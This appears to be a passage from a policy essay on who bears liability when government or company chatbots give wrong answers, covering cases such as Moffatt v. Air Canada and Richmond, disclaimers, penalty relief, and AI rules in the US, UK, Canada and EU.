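If even the second-largest district couldn't audit what a new product did with children's information, Whiteley asked, "How are smaller districts going to do this?" A town with one IT employee can't review source code or argue with a vendor's lawyers, and it may have no one who can spare a week to grade a chatbot's answers. Heavy requirements could lead it to buy nothing, or to skip the checks and buy on a colleague's recommendation. In an interview with Peetz Stephens and colleagues, Rachel White, who studies school superintendents at the University of Texas at Austin, warned against relying on such recommendations.

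Requirements are also harder for small vendors to meet, and they add proportionally more to the cost of small contracts. If security audits and legal work cost a vendor a hypothetical $50,000, that is less than 1% of the Los Angeles contract but about 8% of the nearly $600,000 that New York's chatbot reportedly cost to build. A large company can spread the expense over hundreds of customers and already employs lawyers. Rules meant to exclude vendors like AllHere could therefore also exclude a careful local firm that knows the subject better than its larger competitors.

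A big vendor would probably not have disappeared three months after the launch, which is an advantage for a service people depend on. But a big vendor doesn't guarantee accurate answers, since New York's bot ran on Microsoft's AI and still gave wrong ones.

A small agency can save the most money by sharing checks that don't depend on local rules. Twenty towns could split the cost of one security audit of the same product and share the report. They could also share test questions, as other courts can do with Alaska's published list, but each town would have to check the answers against its own law. The amount of testing should also depend on what the bot does. A bot that gives library opening hours from a public page needs an afternoon of testing and a way to turn it off. If a bot reads children's records, it needs an outside audit, even in a small district.

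Natalie Milman, who teaches educational technology leadership at George Washington University, recommended getting feedback from a small group of the people who will use a tool before releasing it more widely. Almost anyone can afford to do this, and in a small town thirty testers may be a fair share of the eventual users. If each of the thirty asks one question and the bot gives one user in ten a wrong answer, there is about a 96% chance that at least one tester will get a wrong answer. Somebody who knows the right answers has to read the replies to catch it, and a test this small can't establish that the bot is 90% accurate.

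## Who bears the cost of a wrong official answer

Even a well-tested bot will sometimes be wrong, and somebody will act on the wrong answer. Suppose a New York café owner asked the city's business chatbot in early 2024 whether an employer may take a cut of workers' tips, and the bot answered yes. Suppose the owner then kept $6,000 of the waiters' tips over the next year, and one of the waiters complained to the state labour department.

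The owner has to repay the $6,000 whatever the bot said, because the waiters never agreed to rely on a chatbot. New York law normally adds an equal amount in damages, also paid to the workers, plus interest and possibly a civil penalty. The bot's answer could therefore cost the owner more than $6,000 on top of the repaid tips.

The owner can best use the answer to contest the extra damages. An employer can avoid them by proving it had a good-faith basis for believing the practice was lawful, and a dated screenshot of an official answer is some evidence of that. Federal law offers a stronger defence to employers who relied on a written interpretation from the federal Department of Labor's wage office, but a city's answer does not qualify.

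The owner could also try to make the city pay. A Canadian airline passenger won a similar claim, but against a private company.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The bot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But its reply linked to a page where the airline said it did not accept requests after travel.

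An employee told Moffatt by phone that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the refund on 17 November, the day before flying home. The following February, an Air Canada representative admitted that the bot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal treated the case as one of negligent misrepresentation, a five-part claim that someone caused a loss through a careless false statement.

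| What Moffatt had to prove | What the tribunal found |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed a duty of care | It did, as a company serving a customer |
| The statement was untrue or misleading | The bot contradicted the airline's own page |
| Air Canada was negligent | It had not taken reasonable care to make the bot accurate |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement | A customer could not know which part of the website was right |
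| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for full fare |

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member, said this amounted to claiming that the bot was a separate legal entity, a phrase often misattributed to the airline. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and said the bot was just part of the website.

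The airline also pointed out that the right answer was on another page. Rivers replied that it had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the bot, or why customers should have to check one against the other. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy, so that defence failed too.

Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, a total of C$812.02. The itemised ticket prices in his decision give damages of C$670.88, so two addition errors seem to have cost Moffatt C$20.

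The Moffatt decision doesn't bind any court. Neither side had a lawyer, and the airline left out evidence that might have mattered. Hedley (2024), in an email to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially, though he expected many similar cases. Other courts may still be persuaded that a company is liable for its chatbot's false statements, since it would be liable for the same statements on an ordinary web page. For the café owner, the bigger difficulty is that the decision concerned a company, and New York City is a government.

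### When the government gives the wrong answer

In March 1945 a group of Idaho farmers applied for federal crop insurance. They told the local committee acting for the insurer that 400 of their 460 acres of spring wheat were on land already sown with winter wheat. The committee said the whole crop was insurable. But federal regulations published seven weeks earlier excluded wheat reseeded in this way. When drought destroyed most of the crop, the insurer refused to pay.

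The farmers lost in the US Supreme Court's *Federal Crop Ins. Corporation v. Merrill* in 1947. The justices assumed that a private insurer would have had to pay, but held that the regulations bound the farmers whether or not they knew of them. The Court said that anyone who deals with the government "takes the risk" that its agent has no authority to make a promise. Justice Robert Jackson disagreed, writing that a farmer who kept up with the Federal Register, where the government publishes its regulations, "would never get time to plant any crops".

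The better-known modern case also began with an outdated document. Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with a disability pension, wanted to work overtime as a school-bus driver and asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn. The specialist told him the old rule, which Congress had changed in 1982, and gave him an old form that stated it. Richmond earned $19,936 in 1986, more than the new rule allowed, and lost six months of his pension, worth $3,993.

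In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), Richmond argued for estoppel, a rule that stops someone from going back on a statement after another person has relied on it. The US Supreme Court's majority rejected the argument. The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only as Congress has authorised, and Congress had not authorised a pension for someone who earned as much as Richmond did. If a clerk's mistake could create a right to payment, the clerk could in effect overrule the statute.

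Richmond's overtime brought in about $7,400 more than his average pay in the previous four years, so the bad advice may have left him better off overall. The tribunal in *Moffatt* asked what position the passenger would have been in without the false statement. Richmond might have received little or nothing under that test, whereas estoppel would have given him the whole $3,993.

*Richmond* covers only claims for public money that a statute forbids, and the justices left open whether estoppel could ever succeed against the government in other cases. The café owner only wants to avoid a penalty, so the ruling would not strictly settle the dispute even if it were federal. But the justices noted that they had reversed every finding of estoppel against the government that they had reviewed.

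Suing for negligence, as Moffatt did, is no easier against the federal government. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue over wrongs by federal employees, but it excludes claims of misrepresentation. A claim like Moffatt's would therefore probably fail if someone lost money because of a wrong answer from America.gov.

New York's courts are also reluctant to hold the city to its mistakes. In *Parkview Associates v. City of New York* (1988), the city had mistakenly issued a permit for a tower taller than the zoning rules allowed. The state's highest court let the city revoke the permit, and the developer eventually had to remove the top 12 storeys. A negligence claim against the city normally requires a special duty to the person harmed, beyond its duty to the public. The café owner could argue that a one-to-one chat created such a duty, but the case would be hard to win.

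The café owner shares another problem with Richmond, who got his advice from the Navy rather than the office that ran the pensions. An administrative board counted that against him. The owner asked a city about a state and federal rule, so the state can reasonably say that it never told the owner anything.

The justices also gave a practical reason for their rule. If agencies had to honour every mistake, people would bring endless claims, real and imagined, and agencies might give the public less information. Chatbots weaken the concern about imagined claims, because a saved transcript, unlike a memory of a phone call, proves exactly what someone was told. But they strengthen the concern about the number of claims, because one faulty page can produce thousands of valid ones.

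### Reliance in Britain and Canada

British courts sometimes hold public bodies to their word under a doctrine called legitimate expectation. In the leading case, *Coughlan* (1999), a health authority had promised a severely disabled woman and a few other patients a home for life, then decided to close the home. The Court of Appeal held the authority to its promise.

A chatbot user would struggle to get the same result. The promise must be clear and unqualified, and an operator will argue that a warning that the chatbot can make mistakes qualifies it. Courts also rarely enforce a promise that the public body had no power to make. If GOV.UK Chat wrongly tells someone that giving a house to a sister is tax-free, the tax Parliament imposed still applies.

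In Canada, the doctrine of legitimate expectation protects only procedure, such as the chance to be heard before a decision, and can't give someone a benefit or exempt them from a tax. A taxpayer misled by the revenue agency's bot would therefore still owe the tax. But people can sue the federal government for its employees' negligence, so the taxpayer would have a better starting point for a lawsuit than an American.

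### Simple answers to complicated law

The law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky have studied this problem in the United States for years. In *Automated Agencies*, they write that federal tools answer millions of legal questions a year. These tools include Emma, the immigration service's chatbot, and the tax agency's Interactive Tax Assistant.

In *Simplexity*, Blank and Osofsky (2025) use the title term for government explanations that make the law sound simple without pointing out its complications or changing the law to remove them. If a million people receive a simple answer that is right for 98% of them, it is wrong for the other 20,000, and nothing in its wording warns them. Those with an accountant may find out in time, but the others can owe a penalty if the answer was too generous or overpay for years if it was too strict.

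A bot can give a misleadingly simple answer without hallucinating. The tools Blank and Osofsky studied return only prewritten text, as Lawsky points out in *The Automated Legal Guidance Effect*. A generative bot can simplify in the same way and also get the simple version wrong. In their follow-up book, *Automated Agencies* (2025), Blank and Osofsky add that agencies make matters worse by presenting guidance as more personal than it is and by failing to disclose that people can't legally rely on it.

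The obvious reply is that these tools are meant to simplify the law. Few people can use the full tax code, and leaflets and clerks simplify it too. Osofsky accepts much of this, and said in an interview with Daly (2025) that such tools can make the law more accessible even as they flatten it. The disagreement is therefore mostly about who should pay when the simple answer doesn't fit a person's situation.

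Blank and Osofsky have also suggested central oversight and public comment for automated guidance. The reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, thinks they are probably right that current law doesn't require public comment, because the tax assistant only interprets existing rules. Public comment could work for a rule-based bot's answers. With a generative bot, the public could comment on the test questions and source pages, but not on the answers.

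The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, commissioned the research behind Blank and Osofsky (2023). In June 2022 it issued non-binding recommendations that agencies give users a dated written record of a tool's answers and consider whether good-faith reliance on those answers should be a defence against penalties.

### What a disclaimer does

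A disclaimer can protect an operator by forming part of a contract or by helping to show that relying on the answer was unreasonable. In *Hedley Byrne v. Heller*, the 1964 case that established liability for careless statements in English law, the claimant lost because the bank had given its reference "without responsibility". English courts have since become less willing to accept such wording against ordinary consumers.

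*Moffatt* doesn't settle whether a chatbot disclaimer works, because Air Canada never produced its terms. In reply to Hedley's email, Low asked what those terms were and whether they would survive scrutiny if used against a consumer. Business Law Today sensibly advises companies to warn users of an AI tool's limitations, but a warning may not protect a company that invites customers to ask the tool the very question it got wrong.

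A disclaimer gives a US federal agency little extra legal protection, because *Richmond* already protects it against most claims for money. The warning mainly helps the reader, and only if it changes what the reader does. A notice that the bot "may make mistakes" appears above every answer, so it doesn't help the reader decide which ones to check. A pensioner who reads "this answer does not cover people who also have a part-time job" knows whether to check further.

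People can reasonably trust a bot to find the right page without relying on it for a decision. An operator that wants this kind of trust has to advertise the bot honestly, but New York went much further by promising "trusted information" for avoiding fines.

A recent Australian ruling was strict about checking. Bureau of AI's *ChatGPT gave Inland Fireworks a wrong email address* (2026) summarises a news report on it by the country's public broadcaster. Officials in New South Wales had seized A$80,000 worth of fireworks from a small company, Inland Fireworks, which wanted to challenge the seizure at the state's Industrial Relations Commission. The company asked ChatGPT how to apply and got an email address that did not exist. It sent its application there a day before the deadline and received no notice that delivery had failed.

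Commissioner Julian Arndt refused to accept the application or allow more time. He called the case a "fairly straightforward demonstration" of the risk of relying on a chatbot without adequately checking its answers. The company also faces an estimated bill of more than A$100,000 for destroying the fireworks, so a wrong email address may have cost it A$180,000, though it could have lost the challenge anyway.

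ChatGPT is not an official bot, and the company could have checked the address with the commission. If the commission's own chatbot had supplied it, the company would already have asked the official source, and a refusal to extend the deadline would look much harsher. The ruling therefore offers little guidance on how a tribunal should treat someone misled by a government's bot.

### Penalty relief and saved transcripts

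An agency's simplest remedy is to waive penalties when its own bot caused the violation. This leaves the law unchanged and doesn't require paying anyone a benefit that a statute forbids. It also gives the agency a modest financial reason to fix the bot, without the unlimited liability that worried the justices in *Richmond*.

The state could waive the café owner's civil penalty. It should be more careful about waiving the extra $6,000 in damages, because that money would go to the waiters, and waiving it would make them pay for the city's mistake. It would be fairer for the owner to return the tips and for the city to reimburse the owner for the damages.

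A public body may need a law that allows such payments. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, applied *Richmond* to a federal employee who owed interest on a pension deposit and said he had relied on his agency's advice. No law allowed anyone to waive the interest, but the government's instructions let an agency pay interest caused by its own errors if it had authority to spend money for that purpose. Before it launches a bot, a city could likewise set up a small fund to cover losses caused by the bot's errors.

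All of these remedies require proof of what the bot wrote. Moffatt had a screenshot, but many users won't think to take one, and New York deleted its records within 30 days. An operator could let users download a dated, digitally signed copy of the whole conversation. The signature is a code that reveals later changes to the text, so the operator could confirm that a transcript was genuine without keeping its own copy or knowing who had asked.

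The transcript should include the whole conversation because people could otherwise repeat a question until they got a convenient answer. If a generative bot gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, independently on each attempt, someone who asks 20 times has about a 64% chance of getting it at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). Signed transcripts wouldn't stop a user from deleting the other 19 conversations, so an agency should also ask whether the user's belief in the answer was reasonable. For example, a café owner who had already received a warning letter about tips should not avoid a penalty by producing a screenshot of the bot's answer.

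Penalty relief doesn't help people who lose money by failing to act. If a bot wrongly tells a parent that the family doesn't qualify for a benefit, the family misses months of payments but owes no penalty that the agency could waive. The agency would instead need to accept a late application and backdate it. Where a statute sets a firm deadline, as many do, only the legislature can allow that.

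## Laws and rules made in response

Few of the rules governments have written for AI offer misled users money or a later deadline. Most require agencies to list their AI systems, assess the riskiest ones or tell people that they are talking to a machine. Several of the rules predate the chatbot failures.

| Rule | Who must follow it | Position in December 2026 | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US memo M-25-21 on using AI | Federal agencies | In force since April 2025; main duties due by April 2026 | Agencies must stop uses that don't comply |
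| US memos M-25-22 and M-26-04 on buying AI | Federal agencies, and vendors through contracts | Issued in April and December 2025 | Contract terms |
| New York State AI inventory | State agencies | In force since July 2025; second list due on 30 December | No fines |
| New York City Local Law 35 | City agencies | Annual reports, the latest for 2025 | No fines |
| New York City GUARD Act | City agencies | Passed in November 2025; its new office was overdue in July 2026 | Corrective action by the office |
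| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Most federal departments and agencies | In force since 2019; latest major revision June 2025 | Internal government measures |
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Central departments and some other public bodies | Mandatory policy since February 2024 | No fines; not a statute |
| Illinois therapy law | Anyone offering therapy in the state | In force since August 2025 | Up to $10,000 per violation |
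| Nevada mental-health AI law | AI providers, care professionals and public schools | In force since July 2025 | Up to $15,000 per violation by a provider |
| Utah mental-health chatbot law | Suppliers of such chatbots | In force since May 2025 | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| California companion-chatbot law | Operators of companion chatbots | In force since January 2026 | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
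| EU AI Act, disclosure to users | Providers of chatbots | Applies since August 2026 | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Providers and users of high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | The same maximum fines |

### Lists of what agencies use

New York City Council's *Local Law No. 35* (2022) requires city agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year. It covers tools that help to make decisions and carry out policies with a material effect on the public, which doesn't obviously include a bot that answers questions. But NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's guidance to agencies, *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), counts chatbots, partly because it treats giving the public information as a material impact in itself. The city's business chatbot appears on the official list of tools in a report dated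 March 2026, a month after the city closed the bot.

The entry names Microsoft and the consultancy EY as vendors, gives the language model as GPT-4o and classes the bot as "fully autonomous". It describes a service that answers questions about permits, licences and regulations, but doesn't mention wrong answers. The omission is allowed because none of the 18 items that agencies must report concerns accuracy or complaints. A shopkeeper who looked up the bot could have learned who supplied the model but not whether the bot described the cash law correctly. The list would be more useful if agencies also had to report the latest test score and the number of questions in the test.

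New York State's list has a narrower definition. The statute (New York State Senate, *Artificial intelligence (AI) inventory*) covers systems that control or "meaningfully influence" activities affecting people's safety, welfare or rights. It excludes systems that follow pre-recorded rules, so a simple rule-based chatbot would not appear. Zou (2026) reports in *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* that the first inventory had 19 tools from 13 of roughly 100 agencies. The city listed 86 for the same year.

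The state list also left out chatbots that help seven county social services departments with calls about changes to food benefits and other programmes. Zou reports that the mandate should reach such departments because they work closely with a state agency. One of the seven, Onondaga County, said it had not taken part but would in the next round. Leaving out these bots matters more than leaving out, say, a translation tool, because they are the most likely to mislead someone about a benefit.

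Britain's standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public and tools that interact directly with the public, so it applies to chatbots whether or not they influence decisions. Under this standard, the government published a record on GOV.UK Chat that describes how the team filtered pages and tested security. The standard requires departments to describe their tools but does not require any particular level of accuracy.

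### Assessment before launch

In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memo M-24-10, which required US federal agencies to test some AI systems before use. The Trump administration replaced it a year later with OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21. The new memo keeps much of the required testing but drops a general duty to let people choose a human instead of the AI where practicable.

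The strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on matters such as health, rights or access to government services. For these systems an agency must

- test the AI before launch in a way that reflects real use
- write an impact assessment, which somebody outside the development team reviews
- monitor the system, including for changes made after launch
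- give people affected by its decisions a human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.

Several of these duties address faults in the earlier cases. An agency that can't see a vendor's code must still test the product, for example by asking it questions and checking the output. The memo also encourages agencies to make sure that vendors haven't trained on the test questions, a weakness of the testing in Alaska. It calls for reassessment after a significant modification, which would include the upgrade that let Tessa write its own answers.

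These rules may not apply at all to a bot that only provides information. The memo's general definition doesn't specify whose decisions count, but a footnote and the list of presumed high-impact uses both refer to decisions or actions by an agency. If a bot wrongly tells a parent that the family doesn't qualify for a benefit, it hasn't made a decision for the agency, so a parent who never applies has no decision to appeal.

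OMB also exempts pilots of limited scale and duration if the agency's chief AI officer approves them and the agency lets people opt out where possible and follows the testing rules where practicable. The invited pilots of GOV.UK Chat would fit that description, but New York's bot, open to everyone and in beta for more than two years, would not. The officer can also waive a duty that would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, though the agency must normally publish a summary of the reasons. The memo creates no rights for the public, so someone harmed by a breach can't sue under it.

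Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making predates every chatbot in these cases except Singapore's Ask Jamie. It requires departments to complete and publish an impact assessment before using an automated system to make or support an administrative decision. Safeguards such as outside review and human involvement become stricter as the possible effect on people grows. The directive doesn't cover Charlie, the Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot, because Charlie answers general questions and makes no decisions about anyone's taxes. Canada's separate guide to generative AI covers chatbots but is mostly advice.

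New York City has gone further in law with the GUARD Act, a package of three bills that creates an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, though the office has not yet been set up. New York City Council's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024) requires the office to assess the risks of tools before agencies deploy them, take complaints from the public and carry out corrective action. A second bill requires it to set minimum standards for AI that affects the public, and a third requires it to publish a list of the systems it has assessed (New York City Council (2025)). The council passed the main bill by 48 votes to none. A complaints channel would have given the restaurant owner who noticed the business bot's errors somewhere to report them.

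New York State twice enacted similar safeguards and twice repealed them before they took effect. The state's LOADinG Act, signed in December 2024, required impact assessments and human review of automated decisions. The legislature removed both requirements in February 2025, restored much of them in an act signed that December, and repealed them again in February 2026 (Manhattan Institute, *New York's LOADinG Act*). Under the final version, local governments need only list, "to the extent feasible," the automated tools they use in employment decisions (New York State Senate), which doesn't include a chatbot for residents.

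The act still protects public employees. It forbids public employers to use AI in ways that displace workers or transfer their existing duties to the system, and these protections now cover counties, cities and school districts. If NEDA had been a New York public body, the current law might have protected the helpline's staff, but it would not have addressed the advice Tessa gave.

### Conditions on buying AI

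A purchasing rule can bind a vendor that no disclosure law covers, because the vendor has to accept it to get the contract. MeriTalk reports that OMB first issued such a rule for AI in 2024 (M-24-18) and replaced it in April 2025 with M-25-22. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* describes the new memo as a companion to M-25-21. Among other things, M-25-22 directs agencies to seek notice before a vendor adds new AI features to a product they already use. NEDA needed such a term, but federal purchasing rules do not apply to it because it is a private charity.

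A further memo, M-26-04, followed in December 2025. It carries out President Trump's July 2025 executive order against what he called "woke AI". Under the memo, federal contracts for language models must require the models to be truthful when people ask for facts and to be ideologically neutral.

The truthfulness principle is unusual because it covers information as well as decisions, though America.gov's executive order also calls for accuracy. It is less clear how the principle would apply to a refusal, since America.gov said nothing false when it declined to give grocery prices. The contract terms also bind the vendor, whereas the refusals may have come from the operator's instructions.

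### Therapy and companion bots

Illinois has the broadest ban. Its 2025 law forbids offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional provides the service. Professionals may use AI for paperwork and, with a client's consent, for some supporting tasks, but the AI may not conduct therapeutic conversations or make treatment decisions alone. Self-help material is exempt if it doesn't claim to be therapy.

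Nevada's law bars providers from claiming that their AI can deliver mental or behavioural health care, and from programming it to do what would count as professional care if a person did it. The law also bars public schools from using AI to do the work of a counsellor or psychologist with pupils.

Utah allows mental-health chatbots but regulates them. The bot must disclose that it is AI before a conversation starts, after a week without use, and whenever the user asks. Suppliers may not sell identifiable health information. A supplier that documents its safety policy, tests the bot regularly and files the policy with the state gains a defence against some claims. The law covers generative bots and excludes those that give only scripted output. It would probably not have covered the trial version of Tessa, but might have covered the upgraded one.

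California's law concerns companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must publish and follow a procedure for responding to suicidal users, tell users the bot is AI if they might mistake it for a person, and remind users they know are minors to take breaks. Bots used only for customer service are exempt, and most public information bots would not meet the definition anyway.

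The FDA's device rules cover software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, so whether a bot needs review depends largely on what its operator claims it does. A bot for "wellness" can often avoid review, while one offered as a way to prevent eating disorders looks more like a medical device. When the agency's digital health advisers met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, the agency had authorised none. The advisers can suggest what evidence the agency should ask for, but their advice is not binding.

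### The EU's AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Nearly all the bots in these cases already met that standard.

The heavier duties apply to high-risk systems, including AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep logs, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. A bot that explains who can claim a benefit would probably not count as high-risk. If a parent enters the family's income and the bot replies that they can't claim, it comes much closer to evaluating eligibility, and the agency would need legal advice before assuming the duties don't apply.

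These duties were due to take effect in August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Until December 2027, a European agency can launch a benefits bot without meeting the Act's accuracy requirement.

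### Applying the rules to the cases

Many of the rules came after the failures, so the table assumes that each rule was in force at the time, with its present wording. "No decision" marks a bot that falls outside a definition because it only gives information.

| Case | Rule | Would it apply? | Effect on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's business bot | Local Law 35 | Yes, under the city's guidance | Disclosed the bot but not its errors |
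| New York's business bot | GUARD Act | Probably | Could have prevented it, if the assessment checked answers |
| Tessa, upgraded version | Illinois and Nevada laws | Unclear: it offered a prevention course, not therapy | Prevented it, by banning the bot |
| Tessa, upgraded version | Utah chatbot law | Possibly | Disclosed the AI; prevention only if the vendor tested for dieting advice |
| Tessa, upgraded version | California companion law | Probably not | None |
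| Tessa, upgraded version | FDA device rules | Possibly | Could have prevented it, if the FDA reviewed the upgrade |
| Charlie | Canada's directive | No: no decision | None |
| Utah's renewal bot | FDA device rules | Disputed | Could catch unsafe renewals before launch |
| Realfood.gov | M-25-21, high-impact duties | Probably not: no decision | None, though a test would have exposed the conflicting protein figures |
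| America.gov | M-25-21, high-impact duties | Probably not: no decision | None |
| America.gov | M-26-04 | Probably | Unclear, since a refusal is not a false answer |
| GOV.UK Chat | UK transparency standard | Yes | Disclosed the bot and its testing, but didn't prevent wrong tax answers |
| Berufsinfomat | EU disclosure duty | Yes | Disclosed the AI but not the bias |
| Berufsinfomat | EU high-risk duties | Probably not: no decision | None |

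Utah's sandbox agreement is not in the table because it suspends rules for one company. The rules largely do not cover the remaining bots, because Los Angeles's Ed belonged to a school district, Alaska's probate assistant belongs to a state court, the WHO is an international organisation, and Ask Jamie was in Singapore.

America.gov's status under OMB's rules will change when it begins to handle applications. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for decisions about people's ability to apply for critical federal services. If the bot's output determines whether somebody can submit a Medicare form, the agency will have to test the bot, monitor it and offer human review, or document why it is not high-impact.

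The US Information Quality Act of 2000 may suit information bots better than the newer rules do. It requires federal agencies to let affected people request corrections to information that the agencies distribute, and M-25-21 states that the standards under the act still apply. Someone misled by a federal bot could request a correction without having to identify a decision. But the guidelines under the act exclude correspondence with individuals, and an agency could argue that a private chat is correspondence. Courts have also generally declined to enforce the act when agencies refuse a correction.

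### Which rules respond to a chatbot failure

California's companion chatbot law has the clearest link to chatbot failures. Its sponsor, Senator Steve Padilla, campaigned for it with Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot on Character.AI. Character.AI is a commercial product with no connection to government.

Illinois officials warned in general terms about chatbots that harm patients, but the law's statement of purpose mentions no incident. The law came two years after Tessa's withdrawal, though the timing doesn't show that Tessa prompted it.

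The federal memos did not originate in these bot failures. OMB issued M-24-10 on 28 March 2024, one day before The Markup published its tests of New York's bot. The White House (2025) justified the replacement memos as a way to remove "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions" and speed up adoption. Canada's directive, Britain's standard, the first draft of the EU's AI Act and Local Law 35 all predate New York's bot and Tessa's failure.

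The New York City Council's release on the GUARD Act doesn't mention the business bot, which is the most surprising omission. The council passed the act 20 months after the bot's errors became public, and the act's sponsor, Jennifer Gutiérrez, had led a hearing on the MyCity portal. Her complaint that "vendors ran ahead while government stood still" fits the bot's history, but it also fits many other tools. The bot may well have influenced some votes.

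### Too weak or too strict

Critics of the lists point out that agencies largely decide for themselves what to report. Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists told Zou that agencies could reach different conclusions about the same kind of system because New York State's policy is ambiguous. California's agencies reported no high-risk AI. Compliance with New York City's Local Law 35 has been inconsistent, according to the council's account in Government Technology.

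The city's record also gives reason to doubt that another law will be enough. Route Fifty's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025) counts the GUARD Act as at least the city's third attempt to do so in six years. *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (McDonough, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the state comptroller found the city had only partly carried out recommendations on AI from 2023. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the AI laws enacted across the country as limited in number and reach.

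Even weak rules can help, because journalists and auditors can't test a bot they don't know about. Zou found the gaps in the state's inventory by comparing it with contracts and public announcements. Langevin thinks the federal inventory is better because agencies have to consider specific harms and go through several stages of review. But a published entry without a test score would have changed very little for the people in these cases.

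The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favours smaller government, makes the opposite complaint, that rules block useful services. It argues that the LOADinG Act's job protections bar AI from almost any task that public employees now do. It cites a trial in which 20,000 British civil servants reported saving 26 minutes a day with an AI assistant. That trial tested a tool for staff, who can check its output, so it is weak evidence about bots that answer the public.

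The institute's reading of the law may also be too broad. A county's bot arguably transfers an existing duty when it takes over calls that clerks used to answer, but that is hard to argue for calls it answers at midnight, when the office has never been open. The institute has found no formal disputes under the law so far, though such cases can take more than a year to become public. The protections expire in July 2028 unless the legislature renews them.

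The objection is stronger against the Illinois ban. Depending on how regulators interpret "therapy", the ban could prohibit a carefully tested course like the original Tessa as well as an untested generative bot. Utah's exemption for scripted bots keeps such courses available, but it also covers bots with bad scripts.
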